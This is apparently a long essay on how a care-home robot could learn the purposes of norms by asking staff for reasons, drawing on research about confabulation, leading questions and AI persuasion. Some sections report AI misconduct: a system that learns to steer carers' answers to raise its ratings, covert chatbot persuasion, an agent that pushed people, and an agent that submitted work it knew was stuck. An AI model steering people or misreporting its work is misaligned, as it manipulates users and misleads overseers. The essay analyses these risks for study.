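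After preference training on about 3,000 pairs with rationales, a small model's responses beat those it gave before that training about 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Without rationales, reaching that level took about 9,000 pairs. On one of the two datasets, the model trained with rationales also gave responses less than a fifth as long as those of a model trained without them. The model learned faster from general rationales, such as that a response was clear and concise, than from detailed ones.

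The rationales had to be right, however. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each one described a different pair, the resulting model lost 99% of its comparisons with the model trained on the originals. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed lost 87%. Language models wrote all the rationales, so the study doesn't show how well a model would learn from a carer's hurried explanation.

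### When a reason becomes an excuse

A robot that knows what a norm is for may use that purpose to justify breaking it. If it knows that it must shut the door because of the wandering resident, it might still leave the door open when it thinks she is asleep or expects to be back in a minute. It would have no grounds for these exceptions if it knew only that it must shut the door.

Legal scholars have argued over a similar problem since 1958, when the philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. As Schlag (1999) recalls in *No Vehicles in the Park*, Hart thought the rule plainly covered a car. Lon Fuller replied by asking about a Second World War military truck set on a pedestal as a memorial. Others have since asked about ambulances and wheelchairs.

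Hart held that the ordinary meaning of a rule's words settles its core cases and leaves doubt only at the edges. This makes rules predictable, because people can follow them without guessing what their authors wanted. Fuller objected with the example of a truck used as a memorial in a place where vehicles are banned. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to believe that anyone would ban vehicles to keep out a memorial. Fuller concluded that people have to consider a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear.

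A care home needs its robot to be predictable but also able to make exceptions. The night staff rely on finding the door shut, and they couldn't if the robot decided afresh each evening whether to shut it. But a rule without exceptions can defeat its own purpose. Bollards at the park gate keep cars out, but they also block the ambulance when someone in the park has a heart attack.

The bridge tests give some support to the worry about excuses. The agent's reason for rescuing people overrode its rule against pushing them, and it pushed 44 people when it could have waited a moment and still made the rescue. However, in the experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues, models trained on rules with reasons were less likely to twist those rules to justify harm than models trained on rules alone.

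*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that explanations can also help models make sensible exceptions to a policy. Without extra training, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions. After training on people's decisions and explanations, both came closer to human judgment, and GPT-4o also did so in situations it hadn't trained on. The researchers found that merely refusing less often didn't explain the results.

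The robot can reduce the danger by first using a new reason to be more careful or to decide when to ask permission, and only later using it to make exceptions. Suppose the carer's answer leaves it 84% sure that the resident is the only reason for shutting the door. While she lives there, it can also start shutting the garden gate behind it. If it is wrong, it will have caused a little inconvenience.

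Opening the corridor door after she moves out is riskier. With the points from the summer party and a 16% chance of another reason, such as smoke, the robot's expected score is −7.6 if it opens the door without asking and 6.4 if it asks permission first. So it should ask, and it can include the reason in its question: "The resident who wandered has moved out. May I leave this door open now?"

As at the party, the robot can stop asking once its doubt falls below 2%. If carers would say "yes" only a quarter of the time when another reason existed, and always when there was none, one "yes" would cut its doubt from 16% to about 4.5%, and a second to about 1.2%. But two carers who have both forgotten about the smoke don't provide independent evidence, so the robot should be slower to trust answers that could share the same mistake.

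Extra caution can do harm too. A robot that shuts every gate for safety could confine residents who want to sit in the garden. It should apply a new reason to its own conduct first, by closing the gate after itself, and ask before it restricts anybody else. Because nobody may have time to answer in an emergency, the staff should agree on some exceptions in advance, such as opening the door for an ambulance crew.

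## When people's stated reasons are wrong or missing

A carer tells a robot that staff shut the corridor door because one resident wanders, so when that resident moves out, the robot leaves the door open. But the carer may not know why the staff shut the door, or even why she shuts it herself. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over how well people can explain their own behaviour. Their experiments mostly concern choices and moral judgments, so the findings may not fully apply to workplace norms.

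### Explanations that miss the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

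In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, memorizing the pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

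Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain their own behaviour as they would a stranger's, by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. In one test, participants read a job applicant's file and then reported how various facts, such as that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had affected their opinion of her. Their reports about her intelligence matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. Their reports about how much they liked her did not match at all (−0.31). People who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such facts would affect someone, were about as accurate on each question. Critics later reanalysed this experiment and concluded that participants did have some access to their own thinking.

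The finding closest to norms comes from bystander research that Nisbett and Wilson also review. When more people overhear what sounds like a seizure in the next room, each of them is less likely to help. Yet participants persistently denied that the presence of others had influenced them. Similarly, a carer who shuts the door mainly because everyone else does could sincerely say that she does it for the resident.

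These experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who credited her mother's detergent may have named a real cause, even if the word pair made the difference. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stockings experiment by confusing the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper could know that she had compared the weave without knowing why the last pair looked finest.

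More recent evidence suggests that introspection can be fairly accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed in nine features, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. The researchers estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave each feature, and compared this with the weights people reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all the choices, and earned money for accurate guesses, estimated the weights less accurately than the choosers did. The choosers therefore seem to have known something about themselves that these observers could not infer from their choices.

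But they had made every choice themselves, from a list of features, just before explaining it. A carer may have learned to shut the door by copying a colleague on her first shift, without weighing the options. She can probably explain more accurately why she left it open last Tuesday, when she had to think about it, than why she shuts it on other evenings.

### Defending the option they rejected

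It is hard to show that an individual's explanation is false, because nobody else can see what led them to act. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a conjuring trick to get around this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

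People noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who later claimed to have suspected something. Many people then explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Psychologists call a made-up explanation that the person sincerely believes a "confabulation", and they call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

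Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found the ones that did just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. A robot therefore can't tell whether a carer's reason is true or confabulated from how fluently the carer gives it.

People might know their moral opinions better than their preferences in faces, which matter less. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements on the survey but left the ratings unchanged. For example, someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor emails on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should. The researchers asked people to read out and explain these answers.

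People corrected about half of the reversed answers, usually because they thought they had misread the question. But 69% missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to correct answers they had rated more strongly, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better than others at noticing reversals.

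Other researchers have obtained similar results. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants left 39% of 161 altered answers uncorrected. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists experiments on consumer goods, political preferences and psychiatric symptoms. Nobody normally swaps a carer's opinions, but the experiments matter to the robot because they show how readily people can argue well for a position they only think they hold.

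### People who can't give a reason

A carer may also find she has no reason to offer. In a 2000 study that was never formally published, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed some 30 students about acts that seemed wrong but harmless. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* recounts that the researchers also invited the students to drink juice after dipping a sterilized cockroach in it. In the best-known story from the interviews, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students objected that someone might get hurt, the interviewer reminded them that nobody had been hurt.

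At the start, 20% of the students thought the siblings had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32% did. The other 68% still condemned the act, and many said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He took it as evidence that people make moral judgments by quick intuition and add reasons afterwards.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had reasons but had stopped giving them. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average answer was 25 out of 100. They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. Of these, 17 dropped at least one reason after hearing the counterargument, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason. Yet none of the 21 believed that the siblings and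 those close to them would escape harm. Most of those who had contradicted themselves said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed.

In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. Of the 14 who remained, four had condemned the siblings. After further interviews, only one still condemned them without being able to support that judgment.

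*Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) objects that endorsing a reason doesn't show that someone based their judgment on it. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues looked for dumbfounding outside the West. After hearing counterarguments, participants could answer that the act wasn't wrong, that it was wrong and they had a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Half of 42 Chinese students and 49% of 181 Indian participants chose the last answer for at least one of four stories. Since they had just heard their usual reasons rebutted, some may have stopped defending reasons they still held, as Royzman's students did.

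McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn through repetition to classify some acts as wrong, and that taboos in particular get little discussion. Workplace norms could be similar if new staff copy them and nobody discusses them. Whichever side is right, a robot that hears "I don't know, we just do" shouldn't conclude that the norm has no purpose. It also shouldn't argue. If it objects to each reason, for example by saying "But she is away this evening", it may hear fewer reasons without learning which ones the carer really holds.

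### A cause or a justification

Suppose the carer says she shuts the door because of the resident who wanders, but she actually does it because the night manager scolds anyone who leaves it open. Her answer misstates the cause of her behaviour. It can still be a sound justification if she thinks protecting the resident is a good reason to shut the door and stands by it when the robot asks again.

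Which of these the robot needs depends on what it wants to do:

| What the robot wants to do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the staff will shut the door next week | What actually causes them to shut it |
| Work out their priorities from evenings it has watched | What actually causes them to shut it |
| Suggest a change that the staff will keep to | What actually causes them to shut it |
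| Decide what to do itself at the garden gate | A purpose they endorse, and the facts about the gate |

The second row matters for any system that combines watching with asking, because such a system assumes that reasons produce behaviour. If the carer keeps shutting the door after the resident moves out, the robot will treat this as evidence against the reason she gave. That is correct if the robot is trying to explain her behaviour. But she may readily agree that the door no longer needs to be shut and that she shuts it out of habit.

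People's justifications can guide the robot better than the actual causes of their choices. A shopping assistant that knew the true cause in the stockings experiment would always buy the pair on the right. One that believed the shoppers' mistaken explanations would look for good stockings, which is what they wanted. The essay *Normative assumptions* makes a related point about anchoring, a bias in which hearing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. Almost everyone calls this a mistake rather than a preference, but an observer couldn't work that out from people's behaviour alone, because the judgment comes from their ideas about what matters to them.

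A justification can still mislead the robot. The carer may have her facts wrong, for instance if the resident can open the door herself. She may also not hold the view for long. In the moral survey, many people argued against an opinion they had recorded minutes earlier. The robot has better grounds for relying on a purpose the carer gives again a week later.

### What wrong answers do to the value of asking

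At the summer party, a true answer was worth 7 points to the robot. Now let the answer be wrong with probability e, in either direction. When the resident is the reason, the carer says she isn't with probability e, and when she isn't the reason, the carer says she is, also with probability e. The robot props the door open only if the carer says that the resident isn't the reason, so its expected score is

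0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 100 = 7 − 37e

The answer is worth 3.3 points if 10% of answers are wrong. It is worth nothing if more than about 19% are wrong, because the robot then does best to ignore the carer and keep the door shut. Of the two kinds of mistake, wrongly ruling out the resident accounts for 30 of the 37 points, and wrongly naming her accounts for the other 7.

Errors in people's stated reasons also weaken the case for asking about reasons instead of permission. The table covers ten hot evenings. One reason question has the same 6-point burden as before, and each permission question has a burden of 2 points. In this example, permission answers are always correct.

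| Wrong answers about the reason | Value per evening | Reason once, ten evenings | Permission each time, ten evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 64 | 50 |
| 5% | 5.15 | 45.5 | 50 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 27 | 50 |
| 15% | 1.45 | 8.5 | 50 |

If more than about 5.4% of reasons are wrong, asking permission is better no matter how many evenings there are. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of asking permission, since carers can be wrong about permission too. If they were wrong equally often, asking for the reason would still be better from the fourth evening, as before. But a mistaken reason could leave the door open on every hot evening until somebody notices, while a mistaken "yes" affects only one evening.

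Nobody has measured e for workplace norms, and we can't get it from the experiments. For example, people noticed 13% of the swaps, but that figure measures how often they caught a trick, not how often ordinary explanations are true. An error rate of 5% is as plausible as one of 20%, and the robot should act quite differently in the two cases.

### When the staff disagree

One carer may say that the door is kept shut because of the noise, and another that it is kept shut for the resident. If one of them must be wrong, and each is wrong 10% of the time, their answers cancel out. The probability that the resident is the reason returns to 30%, as it was before the robot asked, so the robot should keep the door shut.

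Both answers could also be right, because a norm can serve several purposes. The students in Royzman's interviews agreed that the siblings had done wrong, but 12 of the 21 said that it could have harmed the pair emotionally, eight mentioned inbreeding, and ten gave their own reasons about rules and morality. On average, each student picked two reasons from the list before hearing the counterargument. If the corridor door protects both sleep and safety, the robot should leave it open only when neither is at stake. On the evening of the party, it should therefore keep the door shut if the resident still lives there, which is also what it should do if the answers cancel out.

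Disagreement about what the norm should protect is harder to handle. The staff may all say the rule about the door is for safety, while residents who like to make tea at night find it a nuisance. A robot that asks only staff, however many, won't learn of the residents' objection and may mistake the staff's view for that of everyone in the home.

Counting answers won't settle such a disagreement, since there may be ten carers on the rota and only one resident who could fall down the stairs. Interviews about values, like those that produced the moral graph, can show which considerations people come to accept from one another, but someone still has to decide whom to interview. Until the people responsible for the home decide, the robot should follow the existing norm and tell them that the residents object.

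### Ways to check a reason

The robot can test a reason by asking about a contrasting case, such as an evening when the kitchen is closed. It should ask the carer whether the door should be open, because it needs a judgment to guide its own conduct. If it asks whether she would leave the door open, she has to predict her own behaviour, and when Nisbett and Wilson had people predict how they would have reacted to a different version of an experiment, their predictions were as inaccurate as other participants' explanations. To find out what actually causes the staff to shut the door, the robot would do better to wait until the kitchen closes and watch.

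A carer who has just given "the noise" as her reason may also answer the next question to match it, as people in the moral survey did when they defended whatever answer they found on the page. The robot could ask her about the contrasting case on another day, or ask a colleague who hasn't heard her explanation.

Asking several people helps if their mistakes are independent. With an error rate of 10%, one carer's answer is worth 3.3 points an evening, two are worth about 5.4 and three about 6.0. The robot needs a second opinion only when the first carer has ruled out the resident, because otherwise it will keep the door shut anyway. In that case the second answer adds about 3.1 points an evening, which justifies another 6-point question if the robot will use the answer on at least two evenings.

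But if two carers learned the same story during their training, their agreement is no better evidence than one carer's answer. In the job-applicant experiment, people who had never seen the file gave much the same wrong explanations as those who had, so agreement may show only that an explanation sounds plausible. Having some people judge whether others are honest or biased doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *Normative assumptions* points out, those judgments are also human answers.

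Written records have different weaknesses from memory. An old inspection report might show that the door holds back smoke, even if nobody now on the staff knows that. But it can't show why people keep the norm today, and the danger may have gone if the home has since installed another fire door. Many norms also began without any written record. The robot should therefore raise any reason it finds in a record, as a possibility, with whoever is responsible for fire safety, and keep the door shut in the meantime.

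Finally, the robot should let people say that they don't know. A carer who feels obliged to give a reason may make up a plausible one, and the robot will then act on it. "I don't know why" is also different from "there is no reason". The second would suggest a habit or a silly rule, and might justify opening the door at the party. If the carer doesn't know, the robot should leave its probabilities roughly where they were, with a 30% chance that the resident is the reason, and keep the door closed. Some carers will say they don't know just to get back to work, so the robot could also ask who might know.

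## How a question can change the answer or the norm

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that an answer can't have a negative expected value, assuming that asking changes only what the robot knows. But the wording of a question to a carer may suggest an answer, and having to give a reason may change her view about the door. She may also conclude from the question that the rule is negotiable.

### Wording that suggests an answer

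A leading question introduces new content, presupposes something or signals which answer the asker wants. Asking a carer "You shut this door to keep the resident off the stairs, don't you?" does all three. Even "Why do you shut this door in the evening?" presupposes a reason, and a carer who shuts it out of habit may feel obliged to give one. "What, if anything, is shutting this door in the evening for?" is more neutral.

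In one of her classic experiments on suggestive wording, published in 1975, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed students a short film of a car accident and asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, although the film had no barn. A week later, 17% of these students said they had seen one, compared with under 3% of those whose question hadn't mentioned it. This weakens the robot's check of asking the carer for her reason again after a week. If the robot suggested the reason the first time, she may sincerely repeat it.

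People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes survey research that found this bias in answers to questions about politics and personality. One explanation is that people don't like to contradict someone who seems to have authority.

A robot that ignores agreement bias will be too sure of what it hears. When a carer named the resident in reply to an open question, the robot's confidence in that reason rose from 33% to 84%. Suppose the robot instead suggests the resident as the reason, and carers say "yes" 95% of the time if she is the reason, 40% if the reason is noise and 50% if there is only a habit. A "yes" should then raise the robot's confidence from 33% to only 51%. A "no" should lower it to about 4%, because carers rarely reject the suggestion when it is true.

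Language models now conduct whole interviews, and researchers have begun to check how neutral their questions are. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) describes a system of several language-model agents that asks people how AI affects their work. The system plans its questions by scoring how many topics it expects them to cover and how many new ones it expects them to uncover. The score includes a penalty for length but none for leading questions.

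In their study, 35 workers talked to SparkMe and another 35 to MimiTalk, an earlier system. A separate language model rated the questions for neutrality on a three-point scale. SparkMe averaged 2.96 and MimiTalk 2.97, and only five questions received the lowest rating. One of these was why a worker felt that none of their tasks were suitable for automation. This was a fair follow-up if the worker had just said so, but otherwise it attributed a strong claim to them.

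Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also read 20 of the transcripts. They gave SparkMe 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20 for how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but they commented that SparkMe sometimes asked long or heavily framed questions. They also rated SparkMe clearly better at following up on what people said, so a system that probes harder for reasons may also influence those reasons more. Neither the automated ratings nor the experts' scores show whether any answers changed. To find out, researchers would have to ask similar people the same question in different words.

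*Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a review by Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), reports that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive topics in automated surveys than with a human interviewer. A carer might admit to a robot, for example, that she shuts the door only to avoid a scolding. The review also cites a study in which more conversational chatbots drew out more personal answers, but also slightly more socially desirable ones.

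Researchers sometimes word questions to influence people's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explored ways to get people to compare two paths as a learning algorithm assumed they would. The wordings it considered included "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" At the care home, these questions could get opposite answers about the same evening, because leaving the door open while the resident was wandering was a bad decision even if she happened to go the other way.

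### When giving a reason changes a preference

A neutral question can still change the carer's mind, because answering it makes her think about her reasons. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every feature of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler think that looking for reasons can lead people to focus on poor criteria and use them to choose.

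Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) tested whether people regret such choices by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had thought about their reasons chose a different kind of poster from the others, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. The researchers accept that reflection may make an attitude better informed and less impulsive. But they worry that people, who often form satisfactory preferences if left alone, may abandon them because a contrary reason happens to come to mind.

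Studies using other methods have had different results. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes a study in which people first decided which of 30 realistic products they would consider buying, or completed a structured exercise about features. This reflection helped them describe preferences that better predicted their decisions a week later. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* describes a study in which 92 Australians valued states of health three times in five weeks. Some received a booklet that explained what their answers implied and asked them to reconsider, but there was no evidence that it had an effect. Neither study replicates the jam experiment, since the tasks and kinds of reflection were different. Practising realistic choices may well help people more than explaining a taste they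 find hard to put into words.

Wilson and Schooler could compare students' judgements with those of experts, but there are no independent experts on what a care home's norms ought to protect. The robot could instead consider what changed the carer's mind. Suppose that while explaining the rule, she remembers that the resident moved out last month, and decides that the door can stay open. She has taken a relevant fact into account, so her judgement has probably improved. Now suppose someone drops a tray in the kitchen just as the robot asks, and she says "the noise" because noise is on her mind. From then on, she gives noise more weight. This distorts her judgement, and she might well disown the reason if she knew where it came from.

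Even if one carer's judgement improves, the norm stays the same until others change their expectations too. If she decides the door can stay open, the robot should treat this as a proposal to put to her colleagues.

### Asking which computer to knock over

A robot's question can also affect what people think is allowed. Jackson and Williams studied this in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, using videos of Pepper, a talking humanoid robot. They recruited 60 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of the 58 who passed an attention check, 29 in each of two groups.

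All participants first watched the robot Pepper tell someone in a laboratory that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on one of the computers. They then rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over a computer, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and how permissible they thought Pepper would consider it. Most thought it was wrong, and their average rating was probably between 1.8 and 2.6. They thought Pepper would consider it only slightly more permissible.

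Participants then watched a ten-second video. One group saw the person tell Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other saw the person tell it to knock over "the computer". In both videos, Pepper asked whether to do this to the one on the left or the right. All participants then answered the same two questions again.

The group that had seen the exchange about knocking over a computer now rated the act as more permissible. Their ratings rose more than the other group's, by about 1.03 standard deviations for their own view and 1.04 for the view they thought the robot held. These effects are large, but with so few people the true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6.

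Earlier studies, including one by Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, had found similar effects when people only read about such conversations. The readers imagined the robot questioning them, whereas people who saw the videos watched it question someone else. The effects were about the same, so a resident who overhears a robot's question may be influenced as much as the carer it is talking to.

Jackson and Williams attribute the result to what a clarifying question implies. A robot only needs to know which computer someone means if it is willing to knock one over. Robots' dialogue systems typically asked for clarification as soon as they detected an ambiguity, before checking whether the action was allowed, so a robot that was never going to obey could seem willing to. Even if it later refused to knock over the computer on the left, it would still seem willing to knock over the other one.

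This experiment can't separate the effect of the robot's question from that of the person's order, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. Only one group heard anybody order the robot to knock over a computer, and the order alone may have made this seem more acceptable. The study also measured people's opinions immediately after a short video, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or changes what they do.

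### Checking each meaning before asking

Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, repaired the system by having the robot check what is allowed before it asks anything. When an order is ambiguous, the robot simulates each possible meaning to see whether it could obey without doing anything forbidden. Its reply depends on how many meanings pass. In their demonstration, the robot must not destroy anything or pick up a fragile vase:

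| Order | Meanings that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook | Both notebooks | Asks which one |
| Get the vase | Only the plastic vase | Says it assumes the plastic one, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and gets the plastic one |
| Destroy the notebook | Neither notebook | Explains why it can't destroy either |

In a test of the repair, 80 people watched an office worker order the robot Pepper to steal "the cash box". In one video, Pepper asked whether the worker meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said it couldn't steal either box because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible and were much more inclined to think the robot would consider it wrong. They also found the refusal more appropriate and the robot more intelligent.

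Both groups heard the same order, so the order can't explain the difference between them. But nobody rated the theft before watching, so the question may have weakened the norm or the refusal may have strengthened it. Jackson and Williams leave both possibilities open.

The robots in these experiments asked about orders but never asked for a reason, so applying the results to "Why do you have this rule?" is an inference. It is somewhat plausible, because a carer who is asked what a rule is for may suspect that the robot would like to stop following it. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise noted that "Why should I do that?" can sound like a challenge. But asking for a reason could also strengthen the norm, since a carer who explains about the stairs reminds herself, and anyone listening, why the door matters. The norms most at risk would be those that nobody present can explain, and some of these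 may be important, such as a rule about a door that holds back smoke.

### Why a system might learn to steer people

A robot could also learn to influence people's answers because this earns it more reward. This can't happen in the basic assistance game, where the human's reward function is fixed at the start. But real people's preferences can change, and developers can't observe them directly, so developers may instead reward a system for people's stated approval or for becoming confident about what people want. A system can increase either one by influencing people.

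Suppose carers rate the robot's work out of 10. Those who care about quiet give it 6, because its trolley rattles past the bedrooms, while those who care only that the door is shut give it 10. If the robot asks a neutral question about the door, half the carers still care about quiet and its average rating is 8. If it asks "It's mainly habit, isn't it?", some of that half stop thinking about the noise, and only a fifth of all the carers still care about quiet. The average rises to 9.2, although the bedrooms are as noisy as before. This can happen without any developer intending it, because training will favour whichever wording earns the higher rating.

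Rewarding the robot for becoming more confident creates a similar problem. Suppose it thinks noise and the resident are equally likely reasons, and asks a question so leading that every carer says "yes". The answer contains no information, but if the robot treats it as 95% reliable, its measured uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.29, and it earns a reward. Deng and colleagues avoided this because they knew each simulated user's true goal, but developers can't know the true reason behind a norm.

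### How far steering can move people

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group had a version that covertly argued against their opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion, which shifted their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

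The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and it never came up for 40% of users. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the chatbot's small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive its arguments was still only 0.068. Its users were also slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Open argument can be very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems changed people's views on British policy issues more than elite debaters or professional fundraisers did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as the fundraisers at getting people to donate to charity. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points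 on a 100-point scale to 1.9.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

This suggests that a robot that argues with carers about their reasons would influence them far more than one that occasionally drops a hint. Leading questions are still risky, even though covert persuasion has a small effect. The robot brings up the door every time it asks, and a carer may never have thought about why it is shut. She could also mislead the robot without changing her opinion, just by saying "yes" out of politeness.

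Velez and colleagues also found a possible incentive for covert steering. They generated covert and openly persuasive replies to the same 437 messages and scored them with a reward model, a program that estimates which replies users would prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, so training a chatbot on such scores could favour covert persuasion over open argument. Both kinds of reply were persuasive, so the result doesn't show whether steering people scores higher than leaving their opinions alone.

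### Ways to ask without steering

A developer could have a language model check the robot's questions before the robot uses them. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) does this for surveys, checking for faults such as vague terms, several questions in one and leading wording. One sample comment is that putting "excellent" first in a list of ratings may encourage people to think better of the police and courts. In the SparkMe study, though, experts noticed heavy framing in interviews that the automated check had rated as almost perfectly neutral, so a person should review the wording too. Tirumala and colleagues note that people may favour the first or last option they hear, so a robot that reads out a list of reasons should vary the order.

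A person could also approve each question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, had 17 interviewers work with a partner who read out follow-up questions written by GPT-4o. Some worried that an AI might offend vulnerable people or damage their trust. Zhang and colleagues propose letting the interviewer quickly approve, hold or skip each suggestion, but they didn't measure whether this would improve the answers. A care home is unlikely to have anyone free to do this every evening, though a manager could approve a small set of questions in advance.

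The robot can also ask for a judgement before it asks for the reason. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested the order of these questions on three language models standing in for people in an experiment about affordable housing. Asking for a reason first changed 21% to 35% of the models' choices, compared with asking for the choice alone. Asking for the choice first and the reason afterwards changed 1% to 21%. People may respond differently, but question order could also affect the results when developers test a robot's questions on simulated carers. The robot would ask whether the door should be open tonight before asking what the rule is for, just as Basu and colleagues asked "which?" before "why?"

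To avoid seeming eager to drop a rule, the robot could first say it will keep following it, as in "I'll keep shutting this door. What, if anything, is it for?" This borrows from Jackson and Williams' repair, in which the robot makes clear what it won't do. Nobody has tested this approach on questions about reasons. Shorter questions may also help, since AI was less persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments when it had to be brief.

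None of these measures removes the robot's incentive to steer people. To remove it, developers would have to stop rewarding the robot for the approval of people whose views it may have changed. Carers it hasn't questioned could judge its conduct instead, though they may have heard its suggestions from colleagues. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could look for covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's replies to the same prompts become more political. A care home could run a similar check if the robot stored the exact wording of each question with the answer. Staff could then see which reasons came from carers and which the robot had suggested.

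## Asking too much and asking too little

A robot that asked about every norm in the care home would soon wear out the staff, however neutral its questions were. But if it never asked, it would have to guess, and its guesses would suit some people better than others. Since late 2025, researchers have built several tests of how AI agents strike this balance, though none of the tests is about norms. They give language models long tasks to carry out with tools such as a web browser, and leave out details that the models need.

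### How often agents notice a gap

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 coding and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. In one task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database without being told how quick a stop must be. The agent can ask a simulated person questions, but the person reveals a missing detail only if a question targets it. Agents almost never complete the tasks without those answers.

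The benchmark scores an agent on recall, the share of gaps it asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that target a real gap. It combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that uncovers four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks when given all the information at the start, and 39.3% when it had to ask. On the coding tasks, its completion rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. It asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but only 35% of those in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues think that agents know so much about ordinary programming that they fill gaps with common practice and don't realise they are guessing. A robot that knows a lot about care homes in general could make the same mistake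 about this one.

In 45% of the cases in one category of failure, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

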